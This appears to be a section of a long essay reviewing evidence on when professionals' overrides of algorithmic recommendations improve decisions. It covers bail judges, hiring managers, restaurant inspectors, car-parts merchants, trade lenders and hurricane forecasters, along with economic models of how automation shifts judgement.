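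Professionals may worry that clients and colleagues will think less of them for using a machine. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow had students, clinic patients and medical students read about doctors who did or did not use a diagnostic aid. In all four experiments, participants rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. If people judge doctors this way, a doctor protects her reputation by not using the software, even when it would help the patient.

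Those experiments are nearly twenty years old, and attitudes may have changed. The bank's customers followed the advice of a banker who used AI about 5 points less often than that of one who apparently didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few customers, though, the data are compatible with a penalty of up to about 13 points. Professionals still seem to expect a penalty. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 workers in early 2024 about a future with AI. Those in IT and healthcare expected their social image to suffer because people would wrongly assume that the AI did most of the work. Workers in restaurants and bars expected to gain standing from working with advanced technology. As at the German bank, AI seems to threaten people whose standing comes from expertise and to make people who didn't have that standing before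 feel more important.

### Protecting status or sustaining care

A critic could object that professional identity mostly protects professionals. Doctors who insist on deciding may be defending their rank and income, while patients are harmed by any extra mistakes. That harm could be large. Medical Economics reports a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset, and o3 is far from the newest model. Parsons and Rodman would answer that they are defending the doctor's role in treatment, not diagnosis. But a profession that chooses its own core responsibilities has an incentive to choose ones that outsiders can't easily measure.

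The workplace studies show signs of this motive. The consultants who falsified data did so partly to recover their lost power. In the radiation oncology study, the researchers added a log showing staff when and why colleagues had overridden the AI. One physicist told them that "watching AI mess up is a treat", and that it reassured him he was still needed. Another participant had used the logs to persuade an administrator that each shift needed two physicists. That may well have been true, but people who enjoy a tool's failures and use them to defend their jobs are not neutral judges of when to override it.

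Defenders reply that professional identity also makes people work carefully when nobody is checking. On their own initiative, some of the radiation oncology staff made a plan without the AI every week to keep in practice, and one physicist ran a weekly bet, for coffee, on what the AI would propose. A person who sees herself as the system's operator has less reason to keep up a skill that her job no longer requires. Strich and colleagues also warn that the newer loan consultants did not know enough about lending to question a decision, so the system's errors could go unnoticed.

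*Autonomy by Design* offers a way to decide which parts of a professional's autonomy deserve protection. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better code with AI. Buijsman and his co-authors worry more about professionals losing control over their decisions and values, especially without noticing. In one experiment they cite, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making the same kind of error without it. If a loan officer similarly adopts the values built into a credit score, the bank and its customers also lose out, because she no longer provides an independent check on the score.

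This standard would protect the oncologist's judgement about what a patient can tolerate, but not her speed at drawing up plans by hand, unless she needs that practice to recognise a bad plan. It also suggests that a professional identity can survive a large change in tasks. Strich and colleagues describe earlier research on librarians, who at first disparaged internet search and tried to distance themselves from it, then learned to use it and redefined their role around it. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that developers build their role around a standard of judgement, because a developer who defines her craft as whatever AI can't yet do will have to narrow that definition with every new model.

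If professionals hold on to decisions mainly out of care for their clients, rather than for status, they should hold on most tightly where the outcome matters most. The Microsoft survey gives this little support. Developers' identification with a task affected whether they would let AI decide by default, but neither the task's importance nor their accountability for it had a clear effect. But developers kept more control over design, partly because mistakes there are expensive to reverse, which looks more like concern for the result. Both findings are about what people say they want, so they can't show who benefits.

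Better evidence would link professionals' identity to their clients' outcomes. If doctors who strongly identify with making treatment decisions catch more of an AI system's errors than equally skilled colleagues who don't, identity is protecting patients. If they mainly reject more good recommendations, it is harming them. The supplier of CleverLoan already has data for a similar test, since it can see when a consultant got a refusal, changed the customer's details and tried again. It could exclude honest corrections and compare how the loans approved after such changes performed with loans that only just passed on accurate data. If the altered loans did better, the consultants had information about their customers that the system lacked. If they did worse, the changes restored the consultants' sense of their professional role at the bank's expense.

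## Whether experts' overrides improve decisions

An override improves a decision if the expert's choice turns out better than the machine's recommendation would have. Only one of the two is carried out, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome, which is often difficult with the records professionals leave.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

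Suppose the baker's bank reviews a year of its loan officer's overrides. She lent to 100 applicants whom the software would have refused, and 90 of them repaid. She also refused 100 applicants whom the software would have accepted. If 97 of those would have repaid, her overrides gave the bank worse borrowers, but if only 75 would have, they gave it better ones. The bank can't tell from its records which is true, because it never lent to the second group.

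Economists call this a selection problem because outcomes are visible only for the cases that the expert let through. No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed his court date, or whether a rejected applicant would have quit the job after a month. The bank can't safely assume that the people the officer refused would have repaid as often as the people she accepted with the same scores. She may have refused them because of something the score didn't include, and the bank wants to find out whether she can see such things.

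A second difficulty is that experts sometimes override a recommendation because they want to take more or less risk, not because they disagree about who is risky. A strict judge who jails half of her defendants will probably see less crime among the people she releases than a lenient colleague does, even if she is no better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones.

### Bail judges in one American city

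*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids both difficulties. It studies 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or getting arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

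The method relies on the court's rota, which matches defendants who arrive on the same shift with judges practically at random, so over many cases every judge faces about the same mix of people. If one judge released everyone whom the algorithm considers low-risk, researchers could use her cases to measure how often that whole group commits misconduct when free, including the people her colleagues would have jailed.

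Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers used the pattern across all 62. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would release, who are just over 80% of the total. They repeated the exercise for other cut-off scores to work out how the algorithm would perform at any release rate.

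They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a hypothetical judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 17% of those 80 commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 people with the lowest scores, the rate would have been about 13.8%. Both would have jailed 20 people, so the gap comes from whom she jailed rather than how many.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. After allowing for chance in individual judges' records, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate, with much less certainty, that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants.

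The surprising result of the lottery comparison can be checked by hand. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. These figures imply that only about 9% of the people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released, though this is rough because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot. Bail may be part of the explanation. When a judge sets bail, the defendant goes home only if he can pay, so some of the people in jail were probably poor and not especially risky.

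The result depends on extending a line beyond most of the data, but the estimate stayed at 87% or above when the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that. Without the random assignment, the same records would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

It also depends on the judges aiming only to prevent misconduct. A judge who knowingly releases a risky defendant because he has small children counts as a poor predictor. The researchers could not observe the judges' aims, but they repeated the analysis for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, and at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the others don't seem to have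 sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness.

These judges had little chance to learn from the defendants themselves. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted less than five minutes and seldom included a question from the judge. A loan officer who spends an hour with the baker has far more soft information. The study therefore shows how discretion affects decisions when experts hardly meet the people they decide about, so it is a poor test of the argument that the person on the spot knows more.

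### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others, and the defendants they chose did not have noticeably different scores or criminal records. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the data the algorithm used, then compared each group with its model. In the experiments that Dawes collected, formulas fitted to experts' past judgements beat the experts. The weaker judges were also beaten by their model, but the better judges beat theirs, so they must have been making good use of information outside the algorithm's data.

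The weaker judges had the same extra information as the better judges but paid attention to the wrong parts of it. They were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, which are weak predictors of risk. They were less likely to act on warnings that do predict misconduct, such as a court officer's note that the defendant was a threat to a victim. In a survey, they gave more weight than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

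The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the accused person.

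The better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision (by 12.8 percentage points) or conditions about drugs and alcohol (by 9.3 points). This makes the comparison harder to interpret. If those conditions prevent misconduct, these judges may have been better at deciding what to do with a risky person rather than at predicting who was risky, and that decision is outside the scope of an algorithm that recommends only release or detention.

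Years of experience, a law degree, gender and political party did not predict which judges did well, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Past performance was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.64 between judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases after adjusting for statistical noise.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), public pressure did not improve judges' decisions. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon after, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the claim that people decide better when they have to answer for the result. However, voters mostly hear about the releases that go wrong, and a patient who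 sees the same doctor every year may be better able to assess that doctor's decisions.

### Hiring managers who make exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rates applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Staff turnover is the main problem in these jobs, so the study measured success by how long people stayed. The median worker stays 99 days and spends several weeks of that in paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, which suggests that the ratings contained useful information.

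The researchers then measured how often each manager went against the test. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has hired a yellow applicant over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. The most she could have made is six, by hiring both yellows over all three greens, so her exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

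Managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate was associated with a 6% to 7% shorter stay, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made them more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

This comparison is weaker than an experiment because nobody assigned exception rates at random, and the data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned her down appears to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this problem and the selection problem by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. Those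 passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which suggests they were not accepting shorter stays in return for better workers. The study covers people who do one simple task alone, and the managers who hired them didn't usually supervise them afterwards. A manager who builds a team and then works with it for years has more to find out in an interview and more chances to learn from her mistakes.

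### Inspectors who kept to their own lists

In many jobs the expert decides which cases deserve attention. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studies a large American city whose food inspectors had time to visit only some of the restaurants they were responsible for. In early 2016 the inspectors ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city then added restaurants that two algorithms had ranked highly, shuffled the two sets into one list for each inspector, and asked the inspectors to work down it. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used reviews and other data from Yelp.

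In an earlier draft of the study, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues report that restaurants on the inspectors' own lists averaged 6.8 violation points. Restaurants that only an algorithm had picked averaged about five points more, equivalent to one extra serious violation, such as poor refrigeration. The simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model. Yet the inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had ranked in the top 20, and less than 30% of those that only an algorithm had ranked there.

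The inspectors explained afterwards that the lists ignored travelling distance. But one of the algorithms' picks was often closer than the restaurant they chose to visit next. The researchers also found no clear sign that the inspectors favoured overdue visits, more dangerous violations or more popular restaurants. The inspectors may instead have relied on rules of thumb, since they believed that older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants were more likely to break the rules.

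The selection problem makes it less certain that the inspectors lost most of the benefit the algorithms offered, because nobody knows how clean the skipped kitchens were. If the inspectors visited only the algorithmic picks they already suspected, the rest may have been fairly clean, and skipping them would have been sensible. The researchers checked that the inspectors had not simply visited the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but that check can't show whether they suspected certain restaurants based on other knowledge.

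City officials believe that inspectors have such knowledge. One manager said in an interview that restaurants near a baseball stadium, for example, need more inspections when the season is about to start. All 55 departments interviewed for the published study gave their inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

### Shops that ignored the overrides

The cleanest way to test an override is to record it and then randomly decide whether it takes effect. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a car-parts retailer. The company's software recommended removing poorly selling products from shops' shelves, and the head-office buyers, called merchants in the study, rejected more than half of these recommendations. The trial lasted 12 months and included more than 30,000 products. Some shops followed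 the merchants' overrides, while a random selection of others followed the software's original recommendations.

Shops that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. However, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. The overall result was negative because the great majority of the products were mature or in decline.

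The reason seems to be that new parts have no sales history for the software to learn from, while the merchants have friends in the industry. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who orders them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers know which parts are failing before the retailer has sold any. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers talk about this all the time.

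A later experiment gave a more favourable result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could adjust demand forecasts before an algorithm set stock levels. Products whose forecasts the merchants could adjust were 4.92% more profitable on average than products whose forecasts they couldn't. The two experiments differ in more than one way, so the contrast doesn't prove that people do better when they correct a forecast than when they overrule a decision.

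The gains came from a small part of the product range. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the experiment were new and growing. Kesavan and colleagues show in the study's appendix that the merchants' changes cut the average squared forecasting error on those products by more than half. The merchants also changed about four in five forecasts for established products, but this made no difference to the average squared error. Two-thirds of the extra profit came from the top-earning tenth of products, and the adjustments reduced profits on some low-earning products.

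### Why useful knowledge can still make a forecast worse

The appendix also contains a simple piece of mathematics about when an adjustment helps. Call the algorithm's error *e* and the merchant's adjustment *a*, and assume that neither is too high or too low on average. The average squared error is then var(*e*) before the adjustment and var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2cov(*e*, *a*) after it. The adjustment improves the forecast only if

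cov(*e*, *a*) < −½ var(*a*)

In words, the adjustment has to go against the algorithm's errors strongly enough to make up for the extra variation that it introduces.

Suppose an algorithm's forecast is always wrong by 10 units, and is as likely to be too high as too low. Its squared error is 100. A merchant who moves every forecast by 10 units gets it exactly right when she picks the correct direction, and is wrong by 20 units when she doesn't, for a squared error of 400. Her average squared error matches the algorithm's only if she picks the right direction 75% of the time. If she is right 65% of the time, she knows something the algorithm doesn't, but she still makes the forecasts worse. If she moved them by only 5 units, being right 65% of the time would be enough to improve them.

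Squared error weights large misses heavily, so a company that cares equally about every unit of error would set a lower bar for overrides. But the example shows how experts can have real private information and still do worse than the algorithm. This may have happened to the merchants with established products and to many of the judges. In the second car-parts experiment, the merchants' adjustments added about 2,360 to the variance of the errors and removed about 4,130, so overall they reduced it.

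### Pressure from people with other interests

Even when experts know which choice is right, other people can push them towards a different one. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of another system for stocking car parts. Managers overrode its recommendations for one category of product 48% of the time. The researchers judged that 38% of all the managers' decisions were overrides they probably should not have made, which is about four in five of the overrides. As in the experiments, managers did better with new products, and also with products with volatile demand.

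The company owned some of the shops, and the rest had independent owners, who worried more about cash and suspected the software was a sales ploy. Managers overrode the software about equally often for both. But 37% of their overrides for independent shops were decisions not to stock a recommended product, compared with 7% for company shops. These refusals often kept out products that would have sold. The study relies on company records, so the two kinds of shop may have differed in other ways, but the direction of the overrides matches what the independent owners wanted.

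### Lenders with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly gave some lenders more discretion over credit limits. The lenders were suppliers that deliver goods before being paid, and they were clients of a company that rates the creditworthiness of business customers. For each customer, a neural network produces a score and a recommended credit limit. From the end of November 2018, half of the 428 lenders also got a slider for raising or lowering that limit and an invitation to use it if they had private information. The other half saw no change.

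The researchers compared whole portfolios rather than individual overrides, so they did not need to know what would otherwise have happened to each customer. Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommended limits than lenders without it, but they did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

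The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms that published no accounts and had no presence on social media. For public companies, and for private firms that did use social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without. Before the experiment, one lender complained that the scores were excellent for well-established companies but fell short for some customers he knew personally, and he seems to have been about right.

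When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more orders. They may have been accepting some risk in return for sales, an aim that nobody had given the neural network. Their overrides would look like mistakes if judged only by defaults.

The experiment has limits. Three months is a short time for judging credit, and one of the two measures of success was a later score from the same company's model. Lenders could also depart somewhat from the recommendations before they got the slider, so the results compare more discretion with less. Still, the experiment is the best evidence from lending that a person can add something to a good statistical model. The experiment in car lending could not test this, because the machine and the underwriters worked separately.

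### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting has no selection problem, because predictions don't affect a hurricane's path and forecasters can measure how far off each one was. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, but its forecasters still write the official forecast. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and the center ranks it among its best tools.

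The official forecasts have nevertheless predicted storms' paths less accurately than the model alone. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6 of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model predicted paths better than the center did, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The two were about equal at predicting storms' strength. The forecasters could consult the model, so they would have predicted paths more accurately by copying it.

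Forecasters have several models to choose from and can't be sure in advance which will do best this year, just as the best single ratio in Libby's study of bankruptcies was obvious only after the results were in. The results so far also cover only part of a season, which contains few storms. If the model keeps outperforming the forecasters for several years, though, it will be hard to defend changes to its predicted path on grounds of accuracy. The final word would still matter for other decisions, such as when to issue a warning, which depend on the consequences of a false alarm as well as the position of the storm.

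### What laboratory experiments had suggested

Before most of these field results were available, the main evidence came from experiments in which volunteers or professionals did a task alone and with an AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

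The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. If the pattern still holds, people's changes now make results worse on average in more tasks. The field studies mostly fit the pattern, as the bail judges and hurricane forecasters were both correcting a system that outperformed them. But the car-parts merchants in the second experiment improved on the software overall because they did much better than it on one kind of product. Average performance across all cases can therefore be a poor guide to who should decide a particular case.

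### When overrides help

The table lists the field evidence. The results are not on a common scale, so effect sizes can't be compared between rows.

| Study | Decision | How the researchers tested discretion | Overall result | Where discretion helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail | Judges assigned by chance | Misconduct 2.4 points higher | About 10% of judges |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Hiring | Managers with more and fewer exceptions | Stays 6–7% shorter per standard deviation | Nowhere clear |
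| Kim and colleagues | Restaurant inspections | Inspectors' and algorithms' picks on one list | Inspectors skipped most of the algorithms' picks | Nowhere clear |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Removing car parts from shops | Random shops ignored overrides | Profitability 5.77% lower | New products (up over 23%) |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Forecasting demand for parts | Merchants could adjust some products only | Profitability 4.92% higher | New and high-earning products |
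| FM magazine | Stocking car parts | Company records | About four in five overrides mistaken | New products, volatile demand |
| Costello and colleagues | Trade credit | Random half of lenders got a slider | Credit risk improved | Customers with little public information |
| Lowry | Hurricane paths | Official forecasts against the model | Up to 30% less accurate | Nowhere clear (equal on strength) |

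The evidence that overrides improve decisions is strongest for new cases. In the first car-parts experiment, the shops that followed the overrides were chosen at random, so it is reasonably certain that the overrides caused the higher profits on new products. Interviews suggest that the merchants had learned about demand from their suppliers. It is plausible that experts also do better for the same reason when conditions change, for example when a recession makes old repayment data misleading, but none of these studies tested this. The closest evidence is the finding about volatile demand, which comes from company records rather than an experiment.

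The evidence for private information is good but less direct. In the slider experiment, discretion helped with customers about whom little was public. The experiment doesn't show what the lenders knew, although they had more often written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most. It also suggests that this advantage can shrink. Lenders have traditionally needed to know private firms personally, but a model that gathers more kinds of data had apparently caught up with lenders on private firms that use social media. Most of the algorithms in these studies used only numbers and categories. A current AI system could also read the notes, letters and supplier emails that contain much of what experts know, but none of these experiments tested such a system.

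The bail study shows fairly clearly that some judges override better than others, since the differences between them persisted over time, but the reasons are mostly inference. Medical research hints that knowledge matters. Angelova and colleagues cite Finkelstein and others (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't fit. But Angelova and colleagues also cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no basis in measurable differences between patients.

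A low override rate doesn't show that an expert is skilled. Hiring managers who made fewer exceptions got better results, but among judges, the better and worse ones overrode equally often. To find out whether an expert's overrides are good, an employer has to check their outcomes.

The direct evidence is weakest on incentives. Experts seem to override badly when somebody else gains from it, as with the independent shop owners, and the human underwriters in car lending did especially badly where their interests differed from their employer's. No study here randomly varied experts' incentives to measure the effect on their overrides. The evidence on judges facing re-election suggests that stronger incentives can also change the number of overrides without improving decisions.

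By these standards, the baker's file is one of the more promising for an override. His single small bakery has few public records, its late payments have an unusual explanation, and the hotel contract is too recent to have affected the score. If he had run twenty shops for thirty years and published his accounts, the officer would need a much better reason to disagree with the software.

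## Whether automating routine work leaves more judgement or less

Overrides seem to help most in new and unusual cases, and such cases take time. The loan officer can read the baker's hotel contract and ask about his illness only if she isn't busy checking the payslips of fifty ordinary applicants. Many people expect machines to give her that time by checking the payslips for her. Others expect that machines will take over the interesting part of her job too, or that she will get worse at difficult files once she no longer sees easy ones.

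In ordinary use, "judgement" means weighing a case that no rule settles, but some economists use it more narrowly, for working out how much each possible outcome is worth. A more accurate credit score could leave fewer loan applications that no rule settles and still make it more useful to work out how much each possible outcome of a loan is worth.

### Why cheap machines could make judgement more valuable

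Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Reconciling bank statements is routine by this definition, and persuading a client is not. Many nonroutine tasks fit the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", because people can do them without being able to state the rules they follow.

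Their model has a simple production function:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computers, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labour are added together, so one can replace the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more productive as routine work gets cheaper and more plentiful.

For example, if β is 0.5 and there are 4 units each of routine and nonroutine work, output is 4, and one more unit of nonroutine work adds 0.47. If cheap computers raise the amount of routine work to 16 units, output is 8, and one more unit of nonroutine work adds 0.94. The extra unit is now worth twice as much, although the people doing nonroutine work are no more skilled than before.

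American data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model. From the 1970s, workers spent less effort on routine tasks and more on analysis and dealing with people. The shift was largest in industries that computerised quickly and very small in the 1960s, before most of them had computers. It also happened within occupations and among people with the same education, so better-educated workers moving into new jobs can't fully explain it.

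In 2003, however, Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks, because computers then needed explicit instructions. Today's AI systems learn from examples, so they can do work whose rules nobody can state. The model still explains why people gain when machines do the tasks that accompany their own, but computers can now do many of the tasks they used to complement.

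### A worked decision

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide decisions differently, into prediction and judgement. Prediction means working out what situation the decision-maker is in or will be in. Judgement, in the economists' sense, means working out how much each action is worth in that situation. In radiology, software might predict a one-in-three chance that a mass in the liver is malignant. Someone still has to decide how bad it would be to miss a cancer or to operate on a harmless lump.

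To see how the two interact, suppose the loan officer can offer the baker a standard loan, which is worth 6 to the bank whatever happens, or a flexible one with no repayments for six months. His new shop is equally likely to start quickly or slowly. In each of these situations, the flexible loan is worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and she won't know which until she has thought it through. (The easy months might save a slow shop, or they might only postpone its failure.)

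| What she has | Her best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Standard loan | 6 |
| Prediction only | Standard loan | 6 |
| Judgement only | Flexible loan if it is better in both situations | 7 |
| Both | Flexible loan if it is better in the predicted situation | 8 |

Predicting how the shop will start doesn't help her if she hasn't worked out the payoffs, because the flexible loan is still worth only 5 on average. If she has worked out the payoffs but can't predict the start, she should risk the flexible loan only when it is better in both situations, which happens a quarter of the time. If she also has a prediction, she can use the flexible loan half of the time. Judgement therefore adds 1 without a prediction and 2 with one.

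These figures leave out the time it takes to think. Suppose thinking through one situation delays the loan enough to lose a fifth of its value. With a prediction, she has only one situation to consider, so judging the case is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, slightly more than the 6 from the standard loan. Without a prediction, the best she can do by thinking is 5.4, so she should offer the standard loan. In this example, better software leads her to use judgement when she would otherwise have used none.

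Prediction and judgement aren't always complements. If judgement is very slow, the decision-maker won't bother with it even when she has a prediction. If it is very quick, she would have worked out both situations anyway, and the prediction partly replaces her thinking. Agrawal and colleagues say the two are complements unless judgement is too difficult, but their proof shows that this also fails when judgement is too easy.

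They also assume that only people can judge, but they admit that once somebody has worked out the best response to a situation, a programmer can write it into the software. The most common situations would therefore go to the machine. The strangest might too, because if nobody can predict a situation well enough to make thinking worthwhile, the sensible response is a default, which a machine can apply. For example, a bank could have software refuse every application it can't classify. People would keep the situations in between, which are common enough to predict but too rare for anyone to have programmed a response.

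Even if judgement becomes more valuable, a different expert may end up exercising it. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether the radiologist or the doctor treating the patient is the best person to decide on a biopsy.

### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Most jobs mix simple and difficult tasks, and the effect of automation depends on which ones it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, model a job as a bundle of tasks, where a worker must be able to do every task that the machine doesn't. Suppose a loan officer types in applications, checks accounts and negotiates terms, and that these tasks need expertise of 2, 5 and 8, an average of 5. If software does the typing, the average rises to 6.5. If it does the negotiating, the average falls to 3.5, and anyone with an expertise of 5 can now do the job.

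The model predicts that pay and employment will move in opposite directions. When the simple tasks disappear, the remaining work is more demanding, so fewer people qualify and they earn more. When the difficult tasks disappear, more people qualify and pay falls. Two American occupations illustrate this (wages are adjusted for inflation):

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
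|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over many routine tasks from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was.

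The German bank's lending system, for example, took over the difficult task of deciding on loans. Front-desk staff could then do the job of a loan consultant.

Wages show how scarce a skill is, not who has the right to decide. An accounting clerk may solve harder problems than in 1980 and still need a manager's signature. The remaining work is also shared among fewer people, about half a million fewer in this case. Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann find that in office and administrative jobs highly exposed to AI, people who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those who deal with customers or coordinate others stay and earn more.

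### Operators who take over when something goes wrong

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that workers may do the remaining tasks less well than before, whereas in these economic models they do them equally well. She was writing about chemical plants and aircraft, where designers saw human operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them. The designers still left operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and gave little thought to whether a person could do that mix of tasks well.

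One of those tasks is to take over in an emergency. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills like this decline without practice. An operator who has spent a year watching the controls may therefore handle them like a beginner in an emergency, when the process needs more skill than usual.

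Practice matters for thinking as well as for manual control. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do. She concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

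Her account seems to contradict Agrawal and colleagues, who thought machines might take the strangest cases. The difference is whether a safe default exists. A bank can refuse an unusual loan, and a plant that is cheap to stop can shut itself down. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so a person has to deal with whatever the autopilot can't handle.

Loan officers rarely face emergencies, but they could still lose practice. If software decides 55 of an officer's 60 files, the remaining five will all be as odd as the baker's. She will have more time for each, but after a few years she may have forgotten what an ordinary bakery's accounts look like, which makes it harder to see what is unusual about his. Bainbridge draws on scattered studies of industrial plants and cockpits, and doesn't show how quickly this would happen.

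### Discretion that moves to the system's designers

Automation can also move judgement away from front-line staff without eliminating it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this shift in two Dutch government agencies.

The first agency awarded student grants. Its officials used to know many of the students and had much freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The agency began to use computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions, and after a new law in 1986 they mostly typed in forms. A person looked at an application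 only if the student objected to the decision.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine, whether or not a sign was missing.

Someone still had to decide what the law meant, but that job now fell to the system's designers and legal staff. They chose how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. In the grants system, an administrative court later rejected how they had translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every student in the country rather than only those on one official's list.

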